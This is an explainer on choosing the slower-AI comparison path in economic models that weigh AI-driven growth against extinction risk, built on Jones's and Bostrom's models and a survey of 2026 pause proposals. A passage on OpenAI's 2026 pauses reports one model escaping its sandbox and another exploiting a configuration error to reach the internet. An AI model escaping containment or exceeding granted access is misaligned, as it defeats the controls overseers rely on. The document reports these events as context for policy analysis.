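# Choosing the slower-AI path against which faster AI is compared

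## What the comparison path does in a growth-versus-risk calculation

Economists use growth-versus-risk models to work out how large a chance of human extinction should be accepted in return for faster economic growth from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). AI may speed up invention and so raise growth, perhaps to several times the rate that rich countries are used to. It may also cause human extinction, for example if someone uses it to make a lethal virus or if people lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Economists usually model the choice as one made by a social planner, a hypothetical decision-maker who adds up everyone's welfare.

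In his slides *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) poses what he calls the Oppenheimer Question. In this scenario, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year if nothing goes wrong, but there is a small one-time chance that it kills everyone. Should the planner develop it if that chance is 1 percent, or if it is 10 percent?

Whether faster AI is worth its risk can't be determined without specifying what would happen otherwise. Growth of 10 percent is worth a great deal to people whose economy would otherwise stand still, less to people whose economy would grow at 2 percent anyway, and less still to people who would get the same AI five years later. *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, compares such a technology to a bridge that halves travel time but has a tiny chance of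 collapsing under everyone on it. Whether to open the bridge depends partly on the road people would use instead, and on whether that road is getting faster.

The comparison path is the year-by-year future that would occur if the planner did not take the fast-AI option. The frontier is the most capable AI systems that exist at a given date. Diffusion is the spread of existing AI systems into firms, households and public services, along with the reorganisation that makes them useful. On a no-AI path, nobody ever uses advanced AI and the economy follows its background trend. On a frozen-frontier path, no more capable models appear after a stated date, but diffusion continues. On a delayed-frontier path, the world reaches the same AI capabilities a stated number of years later.

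### With and without

Cost-benefit analysts faced this problem long before AI. Their rule is to compare what would happen with a project to what would happen without it, not to how things were before it.

In *Thinking like an economist 24* (2007), part of the Pannell Discussions series, the economist David Pannell estimates the benefit of a proposed wheat-breeding project. A region grows 1.5 tonnes of wheat per hectare, and the researchers' best guess is that better varieties will raise yields to 2.0 tonnes by 2020. Pannell supposes that work by other research groups would have raised yields to 1.8 tonnes by then anyway, so the project adds only 0.2 tonnes in 2020 and less in earlier years. He takes the difference between the two paths in each year, discounts it at 5 percent, and gets an average benefit of about 0.06 tonnes per hectare a year. That is roughly an eighth of the 0.5 tonnes obtained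 by comparing yields before and after the project.

The situation before a project is on record, but an analyst has to forecast what everyone else would do if the project did not go ahead. The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), the Treasury guidance that departments must follow when they appraise spending, calls the path without the proposal "business as usual" and warns that this "does not mean doing nothing". Its term for outcomes that would have happened regardless is deadweight. Exaggerating the costs and risks of business as usual makes intervention look better than it is, and understating them makes it look worse.

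In the AI case, the before-and-after mistake is to compare life in 2060 under fast AI with life today. That comparison credits AI with every new drug, machine and rise in income that would have come over the next few decades anyway.

### Jones's model

Jones set out the standard model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper later published in *American Economic Review: Insights* as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). The paper opens with a simpler static model, but the version relevant here tracks population and consumption over time. As Tom Houlden points out in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, a guide to the paper, the planner can only deploy advanced AI permanently or never deploy it.

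The model starts from the welfare that one person gets from one year of life at consumption level c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), for γ greater than 1

Today's consumption is set to 1, and the welfare of being dead is set to 0. The utility curvature, γ (gamma), determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. The constant ū makes life worth more than death and is also the upper limit on a year's welfare, however much people consume.

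Jones sets ū using evidence on what people pay to avoid small risks of dying. Americans' choices imply a value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. Jones chooses ū so that the formula gives this ratio at today's consumption level.

The curvature parameter, γ, determines how much higher consumption can raise welfare. With γ at 2, a year of life today is worth 6. Doubling consumption raises that to 6.5, doubling it again raises it to 6.75, and infinite wealth would raise it to the ceiling, ū, which is 7. People therefore already have six-sevenths of a year's maximum welfare. With γ at 3, the ceiling is only 6.5. With γ at 1.01, which is close to the logarithmic utility used in many textbooks, the ceiling is 106, and each doubling of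 consumption adds almost as much welfare as the last.

Jones then adds up everyone's welfare over all future years. Three rates matter besides growth: ρ, the rate at which the planner discounts the future; b, the birth rate; and m, the death rate. They combine into one effective discount rate, r = ρ − b + m, since a growing population makes later years weigh more and deaths make them weigh less. If consumption grows at a constant rate g, total welfare per person alive at the start is:

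U = ū / r − 1 / [(γ − 1)(r + (γ − 1)g)]

The first term is the welfare people would have if consumption were unlimited from the first day. The second is how far welfare falls short of that level because incomes are finite, and faster growth shrinks this gap.

Without AI, Jones assumes that consumption grows at 2 percent a year and that 1 percent of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100. With AI, growth is 10 percent. He sets ρ − b, the effective rate of time preference, at 1 percent. The price of AI is a one-time probability δ (delta) that everyone dies at the moment of adoption. The planner therefore adopts AI if

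U(without AI) < (1 − δ) × U(with AI)

Dividing both sides by U(with AI) and rearranging gives the largest δ that the planner will put up with, the extinction-risk cut-off:

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

For γ = 2, welfare without AI is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325. With AI it is 350 − 1/0.12, or about 341.7. The ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with it is 0.951, so the planner accepts AI at any extinction risk below 4.9 percent. Jones's results for his three values of γ are as follows, first with mortality unchanged and then assuming AI also halves the death rate to 0.5 percent a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

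| Utility curvature (γ) | Cut-off, mortality unchanged | Cut-off, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The values fall down the middle column because welfare has a ceiling. At γ = 2, growth at five times the normal rate adds less than 17 units to a total of 325. Even a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite on the first day, adds only 25 units and raises the cut-off to 7.1 percent.

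Halving mortality has a much larger effect because it changes r, which divides the whole of ū. The effective discount rate falls from 2 to 1.5 percent, total welfare with AI rises to about 458, and the cut-off rises to 29 percent. Jones writes that mortality reductions are "in the same units" as existential risk, so the ceiling does not limit their value. In a second example, Jones fixes the number of births each year and removes discounting, and doubling the length of life still justifies an extinction risk of up to 50 percent. This example addresses the concern that the result comes from extra births, since a lower death rate with a constant birth rate makes the population grow faster for ever.

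Jones cautions, in an interview for SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, that his results are neither predictive nor prescriptive, so these percentages should not be read as advice. The growth assumption is deliberately generous, at 10 percent from the day of adoption and forever after. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains will arrive late, because growth accelerates only once AI has taken over the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that still need a human and slow down the rest. A slower start would reduce U(with AI) and lower all the cut-offs.

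### The comparison path is the numerator

The planner's beliefs about the alternative to fast AI enter the formula only in the numerator of the fraction. The better the comparison path, the lower the cut-off, even if beliefs about what AI can do and how dangerous it is stay the same.

If mortality is unchanged, a small improvement in the comparison path can eliminate the case for AI. With γ = 2, each 3.4 units of welfare added to the path lower the cut-off by one percentage point. A path worth about 5 percent more than the one Jones uses would bring the cut-off to zero, and the planner would then refuse AI that carried any risk. With γ = 3, an improvement of about 2 percent is enough. The cut-offs in the right-hand column of the table are less sensitive. With γ = 2 and mortality halved, the comparison path would have to be worth about 41 percent more to bring the cut-off to zero.

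These margins matter because the risk estimates fall in the same range. In his 2025 slides, Jones cites a survey of experts whose median estimate of the risk from AI was 5 percent. That is just above a cut-off of 4.9 percent, so a modest revision to the comparison path could determine whether a planner goes ahead. For a planner who expects AI to halve mortality, the cut-off is well above 5 percent, and the planner would go ahead.

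The ceiling on welfare also limits which features of a comparison path can make a large difference. With γ at 2 and mortality at 1 percent, no path can be worth more than 350, however rich its inhabitants become, and Jones's path without AI is already worth 325. Raising that path's growth rate above 2 percent can therefore add at most 25 units, while changing its death rate moves the ceiling itself. So the analyst's assumptions about medicine on the comparison path may well matter more than those about income, at least when γ is 2 or above.

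A lower discount rate magnifies this effect. Jones reruns the singularity case with ρ − b at −0.45 percent, so that the far future counts for much more. With γ at 2 and mortality unchanged, the cut-off falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves mortality, the cut-off rises from 30 to 91 percent. The effective discount rate is then 0.05 percent on the AI path but still 0.55 percent on the path without AI. The 91 percent figure therefore depends on the death rate staying half a percentage point higher forever on the comparison path, meaning that nobody ever finds the same cures by slower means.

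Jones's comparison path has no AI, but consumption still grows at 2 percent a year, so it avoids the cruder before-and-after mistake with income. Mortality, however, stays at 1 percent indefinitely, so in the right-hand column, all future progress in keeping people alive counts as a benefit of AI. The path also includes no extinction risk from sources other than AI, such as nuclear war. Adding some would reduce the numerator and make the planner more willing to gamble on AI.

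The model also leaves out waiting, although Jones says in his conclusion that it may be optimal to delay AI until the risk can be lowered. Much of the current policy argument is about such a delay. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, analyses several rules for slowing down a leading AI company. One of them, an option listed by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, during which all the company's computing power serves customers. While the pause lasts, the frontier is frozen but diffusion continues. Gan's own rule, "learn-then-replay", delays the frontier instead. The company puts all its computing power into safety research for some months and then follows its original development schedule, so each capability milestone arrives the same number of months late. A planner who rejects full speed in favour of either proposal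 still gets a good deal of AI, and its benefits and dangers belong in the numerator.

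## Matching the comparison path to the decision being judged

People use "slowing AI down" to mean anything from a worldwide ban to one company putting off one training run for six weeks. An analyst therefore has to pin down the decision before building a path to compare with fast AI. The analyst first states the decision in one sentence, then asks what it would stop, for how long and for whom, and finally writes down the comparison path, which is everything that would continue.

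Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others signed an open letter in 2023. As The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* recounts, they called on all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading language model, for at least six months. If the labs had agreed, people would still have used GPT-4, programmers would still have built products on it, and engineers would still have designed faster chips. Anyone who used a world without AI to represent the pause would have wrongly counted the loss of GPT-4's benefits against it.

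### What to write down

The path needs five entries, each with dates: frontier capability, adoption, post-release improvement, hardware and algorithm research, and the background economy.

Frontier capability means what the best systems can do in each year, and who has them. "No better models" is too vague, because two analysts who freeze the frontier a year apart may be describing quite different systems. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, recently reviewed internal data at the AI company Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI.

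Adoption needs its own entry because it can vary while capability stays the same. Two scenarios in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* assume equally slow AI progress. In "Slow Burn", few organisations adopt AI and the economic uplift is minimal. In "Open Frontier", adoption is significant, the uplift is modest and many more workers lose their jobs. Adoption also trails capability by years in some sectors. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that healthcare AI systems that match human diagnosticians in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and physician training. A one-year pause in training new models would barely affect a hospital halfway through that process.

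Post-release improvement is whatever developers and users do to get more out of a finished model. They can fine-tune it (train it further on particular tasks) or build software around it, such as tools and memory for long jobs. They can also cut the cost of inference (running the trained model to produce answers), so that they can afford to let it work on a problem for longer. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come from techniques developers apply after initial training. Capability would therefore keep rising under a rule against new models unless the rule also covered this work.

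Hardware and algorithm research is the entry analysts are most likely to forget, and it can undo a halt that looks strict. Suppose governments cap training runs at the size of today's largest. Studies of language models suggest that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, though Bengio and colleagues note that the data are consistent with anything from two to six. After two years at three times a year, a run at the cap would match what today's algorithms could do with a run nine times larger, with a range of 4 to 36 times. A cap might also slow algorithm research, since researchers need large experiments to test some ideas, but the analyst still has to assume a rate and state it.

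The background economy covers growth, mortality and dangers that do not depend on AI. Jones's 2 percent growth and 1 percent death rate are examples.

### Five decisions and their paths

| Decision | What stops | What continues | Comparison path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent worldwide ban on building or using advanced AI | All training and all use, for good | The background economy, including ordinary software and medical research without advanced AI | No-AI path |
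| Worldwide halt to larger training runs | Runs above the size limit, until governments lift it | Adoption, post-release improvement, better algorithms, chip production | Frozen-frontier path, adjusted upwards for gains under the limit |
| Temporary pause by all developers | Training of more capable models, for a stated time | Adoption, chip production and perhaps much research | Delayed-frontier path |
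| Ban on autonomous agents only | AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision | Training, chat assistants, scientific tools, human-supervised automation | Fast AI without the agents' contribution |
| One country stops alone | That country's frontier development | Everyone else's frontier development, and usually the use of foreign models at home | Delayed-frontier path, with a delay set by that country's lead |

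The word "ban" needs care because a ban may cover only some AI. AI Safety Newsletter reports on an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. The letter, signed by more than 50,000 people, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until certain conditions hold. Under that prohibition, developers could still improve their systems up to the legal limit, and everyone could go on using them.

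A ban on agents fits none of the three standard paths, so the analyst has to build a new one. That path depends largely on whether the ban covers AI companies' own research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributes the recent speed-up mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If AI companies could no longer use agents this way, the frontier would advance more slowly. If the ban covered only their customers, the frontier might advance as fast as before while businesses lost much of the benefit. The path's extinction risk would also change, probably by more if the ban covered the AI companies.

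### When one country stops alone

Foreign AI developers are like the other research groups in Pannell's wheat example, because they would make progress anyway. Amodei says that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If only the United States stopped frontier development, the world's best systems would stay roughly where they were until Chinese developers caught up, and would then start improving again.

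If the Chinese developers then kept to the American pace, each later milestone would arrive 6 to 12 months late. The delay would be longer if they had depended on copying American models or could not get enough chips. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants chip restrictions and stronger protection against model theft. Either way, the world would still get advanced AI, and so would Americans unless their government also kept foreign models out.

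The rival's AI could kill everyone as well, so its risk belongs on the comparison path. Call that risk δ_R, and let V be total welfare if the rival's AI arrives and nobody dies. Jones's cut-off becomes:

δ* = 1 − (1 − δ_R) × V / U(with AI)

If the rival is only months behind, V is almost the same as U(with AI), and the cut-off is roughly δ_R. This can reverse the decision. With γ at 2 and mortality unchanged, a planner who uses Jones's no-AI path refuses any risk above 4.9 percent, so they turn down AI with a 6 percent risk. If stopping means that a rival builds AI with a 10 percent risk, the same planner accepts the 6 percent risk.

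But this only works if going ahead prevents the rival's risk. It might, since Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that well-directed AI is likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that someone else builds carelessly. If the rival builds its AI regardless and no such defence works, going ahead exposes everyone to both risks. If the two risks are independent, (1 − δ_R) then multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The cut-off falls to 1 − V / U(with AI), which is close to zero because the planner gains only a few months of earlier growth in return for the extra risk.

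So "they will build it anyway" can support either conclusion. I can't settle which from the length of the lead alone, because it depends on whether the leader's AI would actually protect people from the rival's. The formula also leaves out who will hold power, which is partly what worries Amodei when he writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Jones's planner counts only survival, income and length of life.

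A collective slowdown has a different comparison path, because no company continues at the old speed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that increasingly agree on the need to slow down but can't risk doing it alone. Each company compares its own fast development with a world in which competitors press on, whereas governments that could bind all the companies at once can compare it with a world in which frontier AI arrives later for everyone.

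Some objections to a pause apply only if some countries don't join it. Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads Amodei's objection about authoritarian states as an objection to a pause that China does not join. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. Amodei's other objection, that AI has great benefits, applies however many countries take part.

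Whether a collective slowdown is available is a separate question. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that, after Amodei's September essay, President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. The US and Chinese governments have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which falls far short of a joint limit on development.

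A unilateral pause could also be a first step toward an international slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. The comparison path for that decision has two branches, one with a deal and one without, and the analyst has to assign a probability to each.

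### The pauses and proposals of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the August pause, which came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI says it also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, when it restarted the run.

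The September pause was shorter but covered more. OpenAI stopped training, evaluating and internally using its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the company's research environments so that staff could find and fix the weak points. OpenAI barred internet access when training resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

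Both pauses imply a delayed-frontier path, with OpenAI delayed by perhaps days or weeks and the world by less, since OpenAI's competitors kept working. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* refers to "a real competitive cost" from the September pause. Most of OpenAI's loss would be a gain to its rivals, so a planner who weighs everyone's welfare should not count it as a loss to the world.

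Anthropic's summer measures were more selective. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company says it halted external cyber evaluations and paused for several weeks its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, while its other training could continue. The slower path that matches these measures delays whatever skills the models would have learned in those environments and leaves the rest of the frontier almost on schedule.

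In November, Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei calls this substantial. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, reports a model in which the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer. The estimate is low because Anthropic's research continues during the postponement.

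Lifland gets longer delays from a different rule, under which companies must wait before using a new model to develop its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. If companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, Lifland's median estimate is a delay of about two weeks for full automation of AI research and about four weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. They come from one group's model and carry wide uncertainty, but they are a good reason not to assume that a pause delays the comparison path by exactly its own length.

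Governments can also slow adoption without restricting training. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. In such cases, the adoption entry changes but the frontier entry can stay the same.

In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparation, not for a change of pace now. Because the request would not by itself have slowed development, its comparison path is equally fast development without those tools, in which governments that later wanted to slow down would find it harder.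 Comparing the request with a halt in frontier AI development would mean judging a decision that the signatories did not ask for.

Amodei's September essay proposes slower progress. He thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment (making AI behave as people intend) before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He adds that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". This is a delayed-frontier path on which existing models continue to spread. If a planner expected critical capabilities in mid-2028 at full speed, the paced path would reach them between mid-2029 and mid-2030, after more safety research and with a lower risk.

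A slowdown of a year or two is longer than the 6 to 12 months by which Amodei says US companies lead, so the United States could not slow down that long alone without losing the lead or slowing China down too. He proposes to start by placing outside evaluators in each company, then coordinate among democracies and finally seek global coordination, while keeping chips from China. Lifland doubts that this is enough. He thinks very low risk requires many years of slowdown and therefore probably an international agreement.

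### Forecasts and counterfactuals

A comparison path is a counterfactual that describes what would happen if the planner chose differently. A published forecast is a poor substitute because it describes what someone expects to happen, including what they expect governments and companies to do. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give this difference as one reason why decision-makers have made little use of forecasts. A decision-maker who knows that an event has a 20 percent chance still doesn't know whether a particular action would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how timelines would move under different policies.

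The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* shows how easily the two get mixed up. Between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, the institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 members of the public. On average, the economists gave a 47 percent probability to moderate AI progress by 2030, in which AI can run semi-autonomous laboratories and complete coding tasks that take a person five days. They gave 14 percent to rapid progress, in which AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. That leaves 39 percent for slower progress.

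The economists' median forecast for US growth to 2050 was 2.5 percent a year overall and 3.5 percent if progress is rapid. The extra point would make the economy 25 percent larger in 2050, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. It would be a mistake to read this as the gain from fast AI over a world without it. The 2.5 percent figure already reflects the economists' beliefs about AI, including the chance of rapid progress. If the figures were averages, growth without rapid progress would be about 2.3 percent, and even that world would contain a lot of AI. (Medians do not combine so neatly, so this is only a rough guide.)

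The forecasts also reflect conditions that the planner's decision might not change. Some economists expected war, unrest or a shrinking workforce to accompany rapid progress, and their 80 percent range for growth in 2050 under that scenario ran from 1 to 7 percent. The survey's policy questions come closer to a counterfactual. Respondents expected a "Manhattan Project for AI", with roughly $120 billion a year in federal spending, to raise growth by 0.2 percentage points by 2030. Researchers could ask the same kind of question about a pause, which was not among the survey's six policies.

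Scenarios raise a related difficulty. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) set out four futures they consider plausible, which Bengio and colleagues include in their report. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 can quickly do tasks that take people hours but remains unreliable and needs a lot of help. If progress slows, AI resembles a useful assistant. If it continues, AI is more like an expert collaborator and can complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work.

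The OECD's stall scenario can't serve unchanged as the frozen-frontier path for judging a decision to halt AI development. Its date is already wrong, since it has progress levelling off after 2025 and AI has kept improving through 2026. An analyst could move the date, but the cause of the stall is harder to fix. In the scenario, progress stalls because larger training runs bring diminishing returns, computing power or investment runs short, or researchers make no major breakthroughs. If the obstacle is a technical limit, fast AI is impossible, and a government would give up nothing by halting development. After a chosen halt, fast AI is still possible. Companies may go on accumulating chips and ideas, other countries may break the agreement, and governments can lift the halt later.

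The gap between the OECD's accelerating and stalled futures therefore measures how much depends on whether the technology works, which a planner cannot choose. The stalled future can still help with the adoption entry, since it gives some idea of what people could do with AI that had stopped improving. The hardware and research entries have to come from other sources.

A planner may also think that progress could stall by itself. Suppose the chance of this is 20 percent, and the stalled world would be about as good as the halted one. If progress stalls, going ahead brings neither the benefits of fast AI nor its extinction risk, so the planner's choice makes no difference. In the other 80 percent of cases, the planner faces the comparison in Jones's formula. The chance of a stall therefore makes the decision matter less but doesn't change which option is better. The extinction-risk cut-off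 also stays the same, provided it refers to the risk if fast AI does arrive.

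## Building a path without advanced AI

A planner can use a path without advanced AI to judge whether advanced AI is worth having at all. This path is a suitable comparison for a permanent worldwide ban, but it gives the wrong value for a pause.

Suppose governments stop frontier development for five years and then let it resume. People lose about five years of AI's benefits, but an analyst who models this pause as a path with no AI would count all later benefits as lost too, including cures that would have arrived in the sixth year. The analyst would also assume that the pause removes AI's extinction risk for good, although people would face that risk, perhaps a smaller one, once development resumed. The first mistake makes the pause look worse and the second makes it look better, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

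### What to take out and what to keep

The analyst builds the path by deciding what counts as AI, removing its contribution from the growth trend, and keeping every other source of growth.

Economists differ on which AI to exclude from the comparison path. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, exclude only transformative AI, meaning machines that can do every economically valuable task better than people and without their help. A stricter analyst might also exclude today's language models, or even the older machine learning that banks use to catch fraud. Labels such as "narrow AI" don't resolve the question. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, note that most experts still class ChatGPT as narrow AI, while some think current models have gone beyond it. The safest course is to follow the wording of the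 ban. If the ban exempts existing systems, they belong on the path, which then largely resembles a frozen-frontier path.

Taking out AI's contribution is harder. The usual tool is growth accounting, which multiplies an input's share of national income by the growth in its quantity, adjusted for quality. If computers and software earned 4 percent of income and their quantity grew by 12.5 percent a year, they would contribute half a percentage point of annual growth. The income share alone is a poor guide. Jones shows that information technology still earns only a few percent of US output, even though computers are everywhere, because computer prices have fallen so fast. Growth accounting also misses the discoveries that people make with a technology, which are most of what fast AI is supposed to deliver.

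A path without advanced AI leaves out only advanced AI and keeps everything else, including the things that slow growth. Growiec and Prettner use a growth rate of 1.75 percent a year, based on historical data. They say the true figure could be lower, because populations are ageing, new ideas are getting harder to find and countries have to cut carbon emissions. It could also be higher if narrow AI raises productivity.

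Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, stresses that life without advanced AI is not a safe baseline, since 170,000 people die every day and other new technologies may make human extinction more likely. A constant background risk of extinction is easy to add to the comparison because it works like a higher discount rate on both paths. This shortcut fails if AI changes that risk, for example by helping people design vaccines or pathogens.

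### When the trend already contains AI

Most no-AI paths use the historical growth rate of about 2 percent a year. This assumes that people could keep up that rate without AI, which may be false.

In his February 2026 slides, Jones describes one future in which AI speeds up growth and another in which AI is "business as usual". People have been automating work for 150 years, with engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet, while US income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year. Perhaps each of these inventions kept growth from slowing, and AI will be the next to do so. Jones calls this view pessimistic but possible. If it is right, the US may need AI just to maintain 2 percent growth.

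Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, includes a model that shows how this could work. Each year firms automate a fixed fraction of the tasks that people still do. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, and σ (sigma), a number below 1, measures how easily one can replace another. In the long run:

growth rate = fraction of remaining tasks automated each year / (1 − σ)

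With σ at 0.5 and firms automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year, output grows at 2 percent. Growth never speeds up, even though automation never stops. If AI would have done a quarter of that automation and nothing takes its place, firms automate only 0.75 percent of the remaining tasks a year, and growth falls to 1.5 percent. The formula holds only once nearly all tasks are automated, and Jones is unsure that it applies to modern economies, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of its size.

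An analyst who uses 2 percent for the no-AI path in this situation makes the first kind of double-counting error. Half a point of AI's benefit appears on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out and AI looks less valuable than it is.

In Jones's growth-versus-risk model, the correction is to let the comparison path grow at 1.5 percent, while AI growth stays at 10 percent and mortality is unchanged. With γ at 2, welfare on the comparison path is then 350 − 1/0.035, or about 321.4, instead of 325. Welfare with AI is still 341.7, so the extinction-risk cut-off rises from 4.9 to 5.9 percent.

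| Utility curvature (γ) | Cut-off, 2% without AI | Cut-off, 1.5% without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 37% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.4% |

After 50 years, people on the 2 percent path would be about 28 percent richer than people on the 1.5 percent path. With γ at 2, switching from the 2 percent path to the 1.5 percent path lowers total welfare by only about 1 percent, but it raises the cut-off from below to above 5 percent, the median risk estimate in the expert survey that Jones cites. A planner who believed that estimate would reject AI when comparing it with the 2 percent path but accept it when comparing it with the 1.5 percent path.

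The half-point drop is only an example, and I don't know of a good way to measure the true figure. It is also too abrupt. Jones points out that electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy, so existing technology would keep raising output for decades after a ban. Researchers might also find something else to take AI's place. For both reasons, 5.9 percent is on the high side for this example, and an analyst would do better to report results for both growth rates than to pick one.

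### When AI gains go on top of a projection that has them already

The second kind of double counting inflates the fast-AI path. Many analysts start with an official growth projection and add a published estimate of what AI will contribute. If the projection already includes some growth from AI, that growth is counted twice.

Suppose a finance ministry projects growth of 2 percent a year, including 0.3 points from AI, and a separate study finds that AI will add 0.7 points in total. Growth is then 1.7 percent without AI and 2.4 percent with it. An analyst who adds the study's 0.7 points to the ministry's 2 percent gets 2.7 percent for growth with AI. Compared with the correct no-AI path of 1.7 percent, this puts the gain from AI at 1 point instead of 0.7. In Jones's model with γ at 2, the error would raise the cut-off from 1.3 percent to 1.7 percent.

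If the analyst leaves the no-AI path at 2 percent as well, both growth rates are 0.3 points too high. The mistake is easy to miss because the gap between the rates is still correct. But the cut-off comes out slightly too low, at 1.1 percent, because the calculation overstates incomes on both paths, and richer people value extra growth less.

A historical trend can cause the same trouble as a projection. To show how widely published forecasts of AI's economic effects differ, O'Neill and colleagues fitted a trend to world income per person from 1950 to 2024, which gave growth of 2.07 percent a year. They then built several of their AI scenarios by adding gains to that trend. Goldman Sachs's estimate that widespread AI adoption could raise world output by 7 percent over ten years adds 0.68 percentage points a year. The economist Daron Acemoglu's much lower estimates for the United States add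 0.12 points.

Adding the gain from AI to the 2.07 percent trend is correct if the world would have kept growing at that rate without AI. But the trend covers decades when computers and the internet were spreading. If half a percentage point of it depends on AI taking over from those technologies, growth without AI is 1.57 percent. The Goldman Sachs gain then raises growth to 2.25 percent, well below the scenario's 2.74 percent. If just 0.12 points of the trend depended on AI, the trend would already include all of Acemoglu's gain.

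To avoid both kinds of double counting, the analyst removes AI's contribution from the trend or projection, uses the result as the no-AI path, and then adds AI's whole contribution to that path to get the fast-AI path. This requires knowing what the forecasters assumed about AI. Where they don't say, as with the economists' 2.5 percent median forecast for US growth, the analyst has to ask them or try a range of values.

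### Now or never

Bostrom's simplest model uses a no-AI path and measures everything in years of life. People either launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left, since world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, which implies a further 1,400 years of life. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

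(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

The model counts only people who are already alive, so the loss of all future generations doesn't count against launching. It also treats a 1,400-year life as 35 times as good as a 40-year one, although few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying now. Bostrom adjusts for this in later models and writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with his advice not to fixate on the specific numbers. He has also told readers that the model is meant to show only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97 percent, not that a risk that high is acceptable.

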